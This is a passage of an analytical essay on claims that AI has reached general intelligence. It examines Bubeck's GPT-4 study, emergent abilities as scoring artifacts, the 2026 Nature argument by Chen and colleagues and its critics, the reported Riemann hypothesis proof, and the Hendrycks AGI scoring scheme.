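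He did not count this against its intelligence. He said GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level problems and still slip when adding two numbers, so "It's a different type of intelligence." Under that reading, successes show that the model is intelligent while failures show only that its intelligence is unlike ours, so it is hard to think of a mix of results that would have led to a different verdict.

### The case against benchmarks

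Bubeck had good reason to invent questions. OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data secret, and the data might have included any published benchmark. The makers of BIG-Bench, a large set of tests from Google, had put an identifying code in their files to help detect this kind of contamination, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck inferred that the training data included all of BIG-Bench. The code shows only that the data included something containing it, but that is reason enough to distrust GPT-4's scores on BIG-Bench.

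Tests designed for humans take some human abilities for granted. GPT-4 did better than every human user of a website that offered mock Amazon job interviews, but Bubeck himself called it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers assume that a candidate will remember tomorrow what happened today, so they don't test for it. Creative work is also hard to grade. If a benchmark rewards film reviews for resembling the ones people wrote, a model may lose points for writing a better one.

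These arguments justify using new questions but not leaving out the score. The team could have written two hundred new questions, fixed the marking rules before GPT-4 saw any of them, and published every result. In the Microsoft Research interview, Bubeck doesn't say how many requests the team tried or how often GPT-4 failed, and he names no result that would have made him withdraw the claim. He describes a search in which the early questions left him doubtful and the unicorn, which became the famous example, convinced him. A person who keeps asking until something impressive comes out will nearly always find it.

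Outsiders could not easily repeat the work either, because the team had used a version of GPT-4 that was still in development. Marcus objected that nobody could seriously test the central claim without access to the training data. That goes a little too far, since anyone could ask the public version newly invented questions and count the correct answers. But he also relayed a warning from the computer scientist Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, a question might no longer be new to later versions of the model once someone had used it.

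The Register (2023) quotes the team's inference that GPT-4's skills "clearly demonstrate" an ability to manipulate complex concepts, which the team called a core aspect of reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that this inference conflicts with the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that a developer can produce skill with enough training data, without any general ability to reason. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said that the paper showed interesting phenomena and then made "some really over-the-top claims".

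### A concept learned from the machine

When asked what intelligence is, Bubeck told Microsoft Research that "we recognize it when we see it", which is a circular criterion. He said AGI had once seemed an unachievable dream, and he had wondered what the term even meant. He came to see intelligence in GPT-4, and talking to the model made him realise that general intelligence was "something very concrete". To him, it meant understanding any topic, reasoning about it, using tools and interacting with people.

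He had formed his idea of intelligence by watching GPT-4 do those things, so in his view GPT-4 did all of them. He saw no need for a body, which GPT-4 did not have. The resulting definition may be reasonable, and many people would accept it, but the fact that GPT-4 satisfies it can't count as a discovery.

Bubeck did name one test that GPT-4 failed. If a system proved a theorem that humans did not know how to prove, he said, there would be "just no ambiguity". He imagined a future GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This criterion was not circular, because by Bubeck's own account no system, including GPT-4, could meet it when he stated it. It is still a test of mathematics, though, and Hofstadter once similarly expected that playing chess at the highest level would require general intelligence.

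### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Part of Bubeck's excitement came from emergence, the apparently sudden arrival of new abilities as developers make models larger. He described Google models that could do a little arithmetic with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), translate with 60 billion and explain jokes with 500 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and adds that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. It is tempting to treat such a jump as a sign of general intelligence, because it looks as though something new has started working inside the model.

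Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed that the marking can produce the jump. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and that mistakes are independent of one another. If the marker gives credit only for a perfect answer, the model scores *p*<sup>10</sup> on average:

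| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The rise from 0.50 to 0.70 is a big improvement in the model, but it hardly shows in the middle column. On a test with a hundred questions, the model at 0.50 will usually score zero and appear to have no ability. The much smaller rise from 0.90 to 0.99 looks like a jump from 35% to 90%. Counting wrong tokens would have shown steady progress throughout.

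Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked whole answers as right or wrong, the ability seemed to appear suddenly on longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each one, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they also found that even the small models did better than chance.

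In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave a point only if the model's top choice was correct. The percentage would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those rules anyway. In the most persuasive experiment, researchers produced an emergent ability themselves. They used simple networks that compress and rebuild images, whose errors shrank gradually as the networks grew. When they counted a rebuilt image as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, adds that nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, whose developers don't normally use such harsh rules.

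Chance may also produce some jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules per task and about ten model families in BIG-Bench. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although their figures multiply to only about 88,000. Either way, someone who searched all the combinations for a sudden rise would probably find one.

### What later work found

Schaeffer and colleagues knew that their assumption of independent mistakes was false, and later work has confirmed that this matters. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) calls the simple power formula naive and finds that errors at different points in an answer are correlated. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models long, repetitive tasks and found that earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones, so accuracy fell sharply as answers got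 longer. The figures in the table are therefore illustrations, not forecasts, but all-or-nothing marking distorts measurements of progress whether or not mistakes are independent.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is a more serious challenge. It tests copies of models saved at different stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. It scores each copy by its accuracy, by the probability it gave to the right answer, and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. The last two measures have no cutoff, yet all three began to improve only after the model's average error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the same Brier score to make jumps disappear in LaMDA, a Google model, so changing the scoring rule evidently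 removes some jumps but not others.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that coincide across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the answer depends on the task, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that finer scoring smooths out some jumps but not all. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking the scoring rule first, and then whether averaging over easy and hard questions has hidden a smoother pattern in each group.

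None of this shows that the abilities are unreal. A model that can add has that ability whether it learned suddenly or gradually. Someone totalling an invoice needs the exact answer, so giving no credit for a sum with one wrong digit may be the right way to judge whether a model is useful, but it is a poor test of whether something new has happened inside the model.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no research on whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. It could well have one for drawings. If each new model drew slightly better than the last, a person asking for unicorns might see meaningless blobs for several generations before suddenly seeing a recognizable unicorn.

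## The 2026 argument in Nature that AGI has arrived

Sébastien Bubeck's team had called GPT-4 an early, incomplete form of AGI. In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen dropped those qualifications in a *Nature* essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They concluded that current language models have general intelligence if individual people do (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They offered an argument rather than a collection of impressive answers, so readers can check whether any step assumes the conclusion.

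### The argument

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, and clear cases show how much is sufficient. Humans have enough, and a pocket calculator does not.
3. A system can be generally intelligent without being perfect, mastering every field, resembling a human or being superintelligent.
4. Evidence of general intelligence comes in three tiers, each harder to reach than the one before.
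5. Current language models reach two of the tiers.
6. General intelligence is the best explanation of that performance.

Chen and colleagues use "breadth" to mean abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and "depth" to mean doing well in those areas rather than having only a superficial acquaintance with them. The lowest tier, named after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries and consistent superiority over leading experts. Chen and colleagues don't require a machine to reach this tier, because hardly any human does.

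We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. The last step of their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. People make this kind of inference when they wake up to wet streets and conclude that it rained overnight. A street-cleaning truck could have wet the streets instead, but rain is more likely.

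### What the steps assume

Chen and colleagues admit that some people think general intelligence doesn't exist, even in humans, but they set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Assuming that humans have general intelligence presupposes that it is one thing that machines can have or lack, though it doesn't beg the question of whether they have it. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the essay on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, identified this as the important step and doubted that Turing would have taken it. The philosopher P. D. Magnus raises a similar doubt in *Turing cycles* (2026). He calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the essay's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

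The definition also conflicts with the paper's reply to one objection. Chen and colleagues start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics object that language models have no body, they reply that the objection shows an anthropocentric bias, since people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that their own definition is anthropocentric, because it measures systems against human tasks. The alien may be intelligent, but if controlling a body is a cognitive task, it can't do all the cognitive tasks a human can. Dismissing the objection gives Marsh's kitchen a weight of zero again, even though the definition seemed to include it.

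For each thing that models lack, Chen and colleagues offer a comparison to show that intelligence doesn't need it. Stephen Hawking could hardly move, and nobody doubted his intelligence. People have false memories too, so a model's invented facts don't disqualify it. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year, so slow learning doesn't matter either. They cite the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, to show that a system needs no goals of its own. This is the weakest of the four comparisons because people credited the oracle with a god's purposes, as a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) noted.

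The other comparisons are reasonable one at a time, but none of the human cases shows that a system can lack all these things at once and still be generally intelligent. Hawking, for example, lacked movement but set his own goals and remembered yesterday's conversations. David Duffy came closest to supplying such a case on Daily Nous, where he compared language models to patients with neurological deficits, such as the memory loss in Korsakoff's syndrome. He thought such patients could still be generally intelligent. But even they usually have some of what the models lack.

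Chen and colleagues also drew up the tiers after models had already reached two of them, so the results at those levels were known in advance. The performance is no less real for that, but only the result at the superhuman tier was still uncertain.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* objects that the tiers don't measure a single property. Holding a conversation, winning an olympiad medal and revolutionising a science may take quite different abilities, in which case passing more tiers isn't stronger evidence of any one property. Chen and colleagues could answer that general intelligence is a range of abilities, so a good test should sample different ones. Since the dispute is about whether the models are general, that answer would be more convincing if each tier tested a broader range of abilities than the last, but the tiers mostly increase in depth.

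The legal philosopher Brian Leiter doubted that models match experts in his field. He wrote on Leiter Reports that models decide cases more like law students than judges. Judges often leave their real reasons, such as politics or economic policy, out of their written opinions, and models learn from what judges write. A reader asked whether this showed a lack of intelligence or just ignorance. It may be ignorance, but a client who needs to know how a court will rule still doesn't get an expert's answer.

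### Feser's objections

Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that the definition begs the question. He points out that "cognitive" tasks are commonly understood as tasks that require intelligence, so defining general intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks means defining it as the ability to do tasks that require intelligence.

He is right about that sentence, which has the same fault as Minsky's description of AI. But Chen and colleagues also name areas such as mathematics and science, and this list removes the circularity, because an examiner can set a mathematics exam without first deciding whether mathematics takes intelligence. The choice of areas is still open to dispute, and on that point Story's objection is stronger than Feser's.

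Feser also objects that the definition is too broad to distinguish intelligence from a simulation of it. He compares Chen and colleagues to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that the evidence is clear. The miner's find could be gold or pyrite, and his definition doesn't distinguish between them.

The comparison helps Feser's opponents more than it helps him. Pyrite is harder and much lighter than gold, so miners can tell them apart with further tests. Feser allows no such test for a language model. He says that AI programs can often be "tripped up", which reveals that they don't understand what they are saying. But when developers fix the fault, he calls the result a more convincing simulation. He therefore counts failures as evidence for his view without counting successes against it.

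Feser would deny that he is weighing evidence. He argues that we know Penn and Teller do not perform real magic, because we know they use sleight of hand, and a better trick would not change that. Similarly, he says, we know computers only mimic intelligence, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to what the symbols mean. He takes this last point from the philosopher John Searle.

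Brain cells also respond to electrical and chemical signals, and people understand things anyway. Feser therefore needs a reason why brains are different. His reason comes from a theory of human nature that he defends in his book *Immortal Souls*, but most of his opponents reject that theory. When he argues against them from the premise that computers can only mimic, he assumes what he has to show. A reader of his blog made the difficulty clear by asking how people ever learn meanings, when they too can learn only from the sounds and behaviour of others.

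Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. This definition would be a reasonable basis for a test, but his view of computers determines the result in advance. The reader who asked how people learn meanings also thought that revolutionary mathematical discoveries made by a computer without human help might prove Feser wrong. Another reader replied that this missed the point, because no performance could amount to thinking.

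The word "mimicry" doesn't have to beg the question. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* says that a system mimics an ability if it produces the usual signs of it without the mechanism that the ability ordinarily requires. People can then examine a system to determine whether it is mimicking, if they agree on which mechanism the ability requires.

### General intelligence as the best explanation

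If general intelligence is simply broad and strong performance, it can't explain that performance. Molière mocked this kind of explanation through a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Chen and colleagues' explanation is a little better because it rules out some alternatives, just as saying that a student passed an exam through ability rules out luck and a stolen answer key.

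Chen and colleagues mainly want to rule out the "stochastic parrot", the idea that a language model only recombines patterns from its training data, without understanding, and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Ruling that out doesn't establish general intelligence, because a model might instead have thousands of separate skills, learned from a vast amount of text and practice, that together cover most of what examiners ask. If such a collection of skills counts as general intelligence, Chen and colleagues are right by definition; otherwise they need to say what the difference is, and their tiers don't test for it. Bergen concedes in an article by Erika Johnson of their university that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

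The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts that we infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, but he says the inference should use all the evidence, including how the thing was made. He wrote on Daily Nous that he can tell at a glance whether an item in a grocery store was grown, but that a glance would no longer be enough if he knew the shelves might hold carefully made imitation fruit.

Maudlin is right that the background matters. A system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing will probably sound like a person whether or not it is intelligent, so sounding like a person is weak evidence of intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, goes further and calls it circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests. This objection is strong against the conversational tier but much weaker for tasks that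 a system could imitate only by doing them. Salvaggio himself observes that code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same goes for a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that different processes can produce the same output. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. That didn't show that the pigeons could reason flexibly. They also describe a recent study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lose confidence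 or hold back, while the models stayed confident.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude from this that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into the processes behind it. The news study suggests otherwise, because the researchers discovered the difference by looking at behaviour, including how confident the models were as well as their verdicts. The study also shows only that models judge news differently from people. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* distinguishes thinking *as* people do from thinking *as well as* people do, and Chen and colleagues claimed only the second. A critic using this study to refute them would have to argue that the models judged worse. Overconfidence on thin evidence may well be worse, but many people are overconfident in the same way.

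Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, denies that people and models are comparable black boxes. Nobody can fully explain how the human mind works, so we have to explain what people do by their intelligence. Vannacci argues that we have another explanation for what a language model does, because engineers built it to predict the next token and know that it does so. AGI would therefore require behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully explain.

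No model could meet that requirement, because it would have to do something that its own program did not make it do. Saying that a model predicts tokens also explains little. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, predicted tokens too and could barely do arithmetic, so something else has to explain why one such system solves hard problems and another doesn't. If neuroscientists worked out the full mechanism of the brain, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent.

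### When a sceptic may retreat

Chen and colleagues argue that the stochastic-parrot hypothesis is not a serious scientific theory because no success by a model ever seems to count against it. Its supporters predict that models will fail at some task, and when a model succeeds, they predict that it will fail at a slightly harder one.

People sometimes have good reason to stop using a test of general intelligence after a machine passes it. The way chess programs won, for example, justified no longer treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, even for people with no wish to deny that machines could have it. But a machine's passing a test is not enough reason by itself to reject the test.

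A sceptic who drops one test should also name the next one in advance and say what would follow if a machine passed it. When someone on Leiter Reports asked what would convince the doubters, one answer was a machine that reliably handled every detail of every non-manual job and social interaction. That standard at least allows a machine to succeed, but no human could meet it, so it can't be a requirement for the kind of intelligence people have.

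People who believe AGI has arrived can also protect their claim by dropping any requirement that models fail to meet. The 1994 definition of intelligence that Bubeck's team used included learning quickly, which Chen and colleagues now treat as inessential. They argue that a chess master who learned slowly is still a master. This reasoning applies to people as well as machines, which counts in its favour. Still, most people would call a student more intelligent than an equally skilled one who took ten times as long to learn.

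Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the essay weakens the term "AGI", which they say originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. In *Turing cycles*, Magnus says instead that people adopted the term fairly recently for something beyond ordinary AI, because marketers had applied "AI" to all sorts of machine learning. He adds that many people use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence". Since critics of the essay disagree about what the term used to mean, its history is unlikely to settle what it should mean now.

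### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Scientific American quoted the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion. In October OpenAI released another 722 mathematical manuscripts. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm the next day that every step was valid.

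Proving the Riemann hypothesis is an unusually good test because people had proposed it as one beforehand. Bubeck said in 2023 that such a proof would leave no ambiguity about a machine's intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky says that with earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving just the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That explanation is less plausible for a problem chosen in advance.

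Few people expected the test to come out this way so soon. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Häggström also mentions a suggestion that a problem solved sooner than expected must have been easier than expected. Without independent evidence that it was easy, such as a short proof that everyone had overlooked, this is the bad kind of retreat, because anyone could say the same about any problem a machine solves.

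The proof is almost certainly a revolutionary discovery, at least within mathematics. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember it as the moment when they realised that AI had overtaken humans at arguably the hardest kind of mental work. The proof partly meets the superhuman tier's other requirement, consistent superiority over leading experts. But the work involved a leading expert, Alpöge, who says he guided it to the right setting, where two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler case might combine. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof also doesn't show that AI is superior to experts in other fields, such as law or medicine.

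Chen and colleagues can count a revolutionary discovery as strong evidence of generality even though they don't require one. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being general, and that in a given year a general system has a 10% chance of making such a discovery, while any other system has a 1% chance. A discovery raises the chance that the system is general to about 91%, while a year without one lowers it only to about 48%. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the 1% figure, however. A system that was superb at mathematics and mediocre at everything else might be just as likely as a general one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in which case a proof wouldn't help distinguish between them.

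The apparent proof of the Riemann hypothesis does rule out cruder versions of the claim that language models are parrots. In February a commenter on Leiter Reports had written that there was no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any. Aaronson (2026) rejected the parrot claim ironically in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, but had to add a note because many readers thought he was belittling the models. A sceptic can still say that the proof recombines existing ideas. But if recombining ideas can prove the Riemann hypothesis, calling a system's work recombination no longer shows that the system lacks intelligence.

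In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede respond by changing what counts as a proof. They want a proof to be something that people can share, understand and gain insight from. Claude's explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages, so it doesn't qualify yet. The timing looks suspicious, and the article's introduction calls the definition new, but the demand behind it is older. Some mathematicians made a similar complaint in 1976, when two colleagues used a computer to check the many cases of the four-colour theorem. It is a respectable view about what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on general intelligence, because a system can find a correct argument even if the argument is too long for anyone to follow.

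None of the sceptics appears to have conceded. The proof changes nothing for Feser and Vannacci, because neither would accept any performance as sufficient. It bears more on Marcus's position. In February he and his co-authors dismissed AI solutions to some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because such a problem may have stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty, which cannot be said of the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström recalls that in 2024 Marcus had also accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve it.

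Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. If it had, he argues, the work would not have needed a human mathematician to guide it. He and his co-authors had already criticized models' dependence on human help in February, so he did not invent the objection in response to this result. But proving the hypothesis without guidance is far too strict a requirement for general intelligence. Generally intelligent people had tried and failed to prove it since 1859, and mathematicians routinely rely on one another's guidance.

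Marcus has a better argument in the same post. Lean can check every step of a proof, and Alpöge and Claude could draw on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already written for it. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on this kind of checking would help mathematics more than other fields. His argument offers an alternative to general intelligence as an explanation for the proof. He likens the result to Deep Blue's victory, which led to little outside chess. Claude, unlike Deep Blue, can also write essays and computer programs, but the comparison may still hold for the method used in the proof. If Marcus is right, progress should be much slower on problems in medicine or business whose answers no program can check. That prediction could turn out to be false, and it would be more useful if he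 named the problems and set a deadline.

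## The definition of AGI built on human ability tests

Language models had already reached two of the three tiers when Chen and colleagues drew them up. A few months earlier, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had looked for a standard that depended less on existing models. They took a list of mental abilities from about a century of research on people, most of which predates language models. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and turn this definition into a score from 0% to 100%. The paper's 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the list, and the sceptic Gary Marcus.

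### Ten domains from human test scores

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for the theory comes from correlations between people's scores on different tests. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation of shapes and mental paper folding. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.7 and the two spatial tests at 0.6, but a verbal test and a spatial test correlate at only 0.3. A natural explanation is that people differ in two broad abilities, one verbal and one spatial, which are loosely related.

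Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such clusters among dozens of tests at once. Psychologists have applied it to many collections of tests, and the theory describes the clusters that kept appearing, with narrow abilities grouped under broad ones. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

Nobody could have chosen those clusters to help or hinder GPT-5. A developer whose model has no lasting memory might like to leave memory out of the definition, but would have to explain why it departed from a published list. Hendrycks and colleagues arranged the abilities into ten domains worth 10% each. They left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators, so Marsh's cooking test still counts for nothing. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

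| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete an unfamiliar visual pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
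| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a noisy recording | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Say "hello" immediately on request | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

To test long-term storage, an examiner gives the system a story, a phone number or a set of faces, then asks about it in a new session after the equivalent of at least 48 hours of other experience. Both models scored zero. Developers often work around this weakness by putting everything the model might need into a very long prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues call that a "capability contortion" that hides the gap. The examiner must also switch off external tools. It is debatable whether this should rule out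 notes that an AI agent keeps in its own files, since people also keep notes, though they don't use them during a memory test.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published scores for models released in 2026.

### What the weights change

Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the domains equally because they wanted to reward breadth and did not know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems strongly predict performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give such reasoning extra weight. They point out that this need not be true of AI systems, and they describe the equal weights as an expression of "agnosticism". They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

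GPT-5's score depends heavily on this choice. Suppose that knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count for 20% each, and that the other seven domains share the remaining 40% equally. With each domain marked out of 100, the total becomes:

0.20 × (90 + 100 + 100) + 0.40 × (70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 7 = 58 + 16 = 74

If the three memory domains get the 20% shares instead, the total is 44%. Someone who thinks of intelligence mainly as learning could therefore report 74% for a model, while someone who thinks of it mainly as memory could report 44% for the same model.

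An equally weighted score also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. The speed domain combines three of the theory's broad abilities, and the knowledge domain combines two. Weighting the thirteen broad abilities equally, instead of the ten domains, would give GPT-5 about 55%, so the division hardly changes its score.

Any weighted average lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. A geometric mean would fit this comparison better. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for storage would reduce its total to 0%. But one point out of ten for storage would then raise the total to about 49%, which is a large change for a single point. Hendrycks and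 colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, and the profile is the more useful of the two.

However, the choice of weights doesn't change whether GPT-5 counts as AGI. Under the definition, "100% signifies AGI", and a weighted average can reach 100% only if the system gets full marks in every domain with any weight. GPT-5 therefore falls short under any weighting that counts all ten domains. The weights matter to readers who take its score of 57% to mean that it is a little over halfway to AGI. Even with the right weights, the score wouldn't mean that, since the last ten points may take far more work than the first fifty.

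### A pass mark that most people would miss

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ and does not specify a score at which general intelligence begins. The 100% mark is the definition's own stipulation, and it is much stricter than "a well-educated adult" suggests.

Hendrycks and colleagues test induction with pattern puzzles such as Raven's matrices, and give all four points only from the 90th percentile upwards. A person who does better than 85% of people on these puzzles would get two points, and so could not reach 100% overall. A system earns a point on each of the ten speed subtests if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. About half of such adults are slower on any one subtest. If the ten speeds were unrelated, only about one in a thousand of these adults would earn all ten points. The speeds are related, so the true share is larger, but most well-educated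 adults would still lose at least one point.

Under the definition, a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just somebody with a college degree. Humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence, yet most of them would score below 100%. A system that scored 100% would have a strong claim to be AGI, but one that scored 90% might have abilities as broad as those of many people whose general intelligence nobody doubts.

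### Subtests for machines

About a tenth of the points come from subtests that were added for machines or changed substantially. Three points are for generating images and videos, and three are for the quality and responsiveness of the system's synthesized voice. Four are for not making up facts, such as details of a fictional campaign by Napoleon in South Africa. One is for remembering a user's preferences, such as using an Oxford comma in every list.

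The authors admit that image generation has no exact human equivalent, since people can picture a simple scene but often need tools to show others a complicated one. They include it as a stand-in for imagination. One of their sample tasks is to generate a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which few well-educated adults could do by themselves.

These additions slightly lowered GPT-5's score. It earned 4 of the 11 points on them and 53 of the other 89, so it would have scored about 60% without them.

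Knowledge of particular models also affected the sample questions. One is how many times the letter "r" occurs in "raspberry", which is similar to a question about "strawberry" that chatbots famously got wrong. Another is whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger. To get full marks for visual reasoning, a system must also score above 80% on a clock-reading test described in its subtitle as something humans can do and language models can't. These questions are fair because people find them easy, but someone who had never seen a chatbot fail would hardly have thought of them.

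Some such additions were necessary because the human research relies on factor analysis, which works on differences between people and so can't detect an ability that everybody has to the same degree. If all 1,000 people in the example were equally able to tell their own memories from things they had just invented, scores on a test of that ability would not correlate with scores on any other test, and no psychologist would add the ability to the map. The definition includes an ability of this kind because its authors noticed that models lack it. People may all share other abilities that no one has yet thought to test in a machine.

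Some pass marks are based on familiar AI benchmarks. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues treat a score above 85% on Winogrande as strong evidence that a system understands sentences. But, as Roitblat objected, such a score does not show how a model solved the puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues do require checks for memorised answers, and they suggest rewording questions to catch systems trained on the test.

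### What it takes to compare people with models

The definition is also meant to establish whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as humans, not just whether they can do the tasks. A claim about such a construct needs evidence that a test relates to it in the same way in people and in models. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and they developed the idea to check whether tests are fair to different groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers.

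Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain it with a simple model of a test item:

score = starting level + loading × ability + noise

The loading is the number of points that one extra unit of ability adds to the score. If the starting level for people is 50 and the loading is 10, a score of 80 indicates an ability of 3, ignoring the noise. If language models have a starting level of 75 because they saw many similar questions in training, and the loading is still 10, a model that scores 80 has an ability of 0.5. If the loading for models were zero, their scores would not measure the ability.

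Sühr and colleagues take the strict definition of invariance from the psychometrician William Meredith. A test is invariant if *F*(*X* | *ability*, *group*) = *F*(*X* | *ability*), where *F* is the distribution of scores *X*. This means that once a tester knows someone's ability, learning their group should not change the scores the tester expects.

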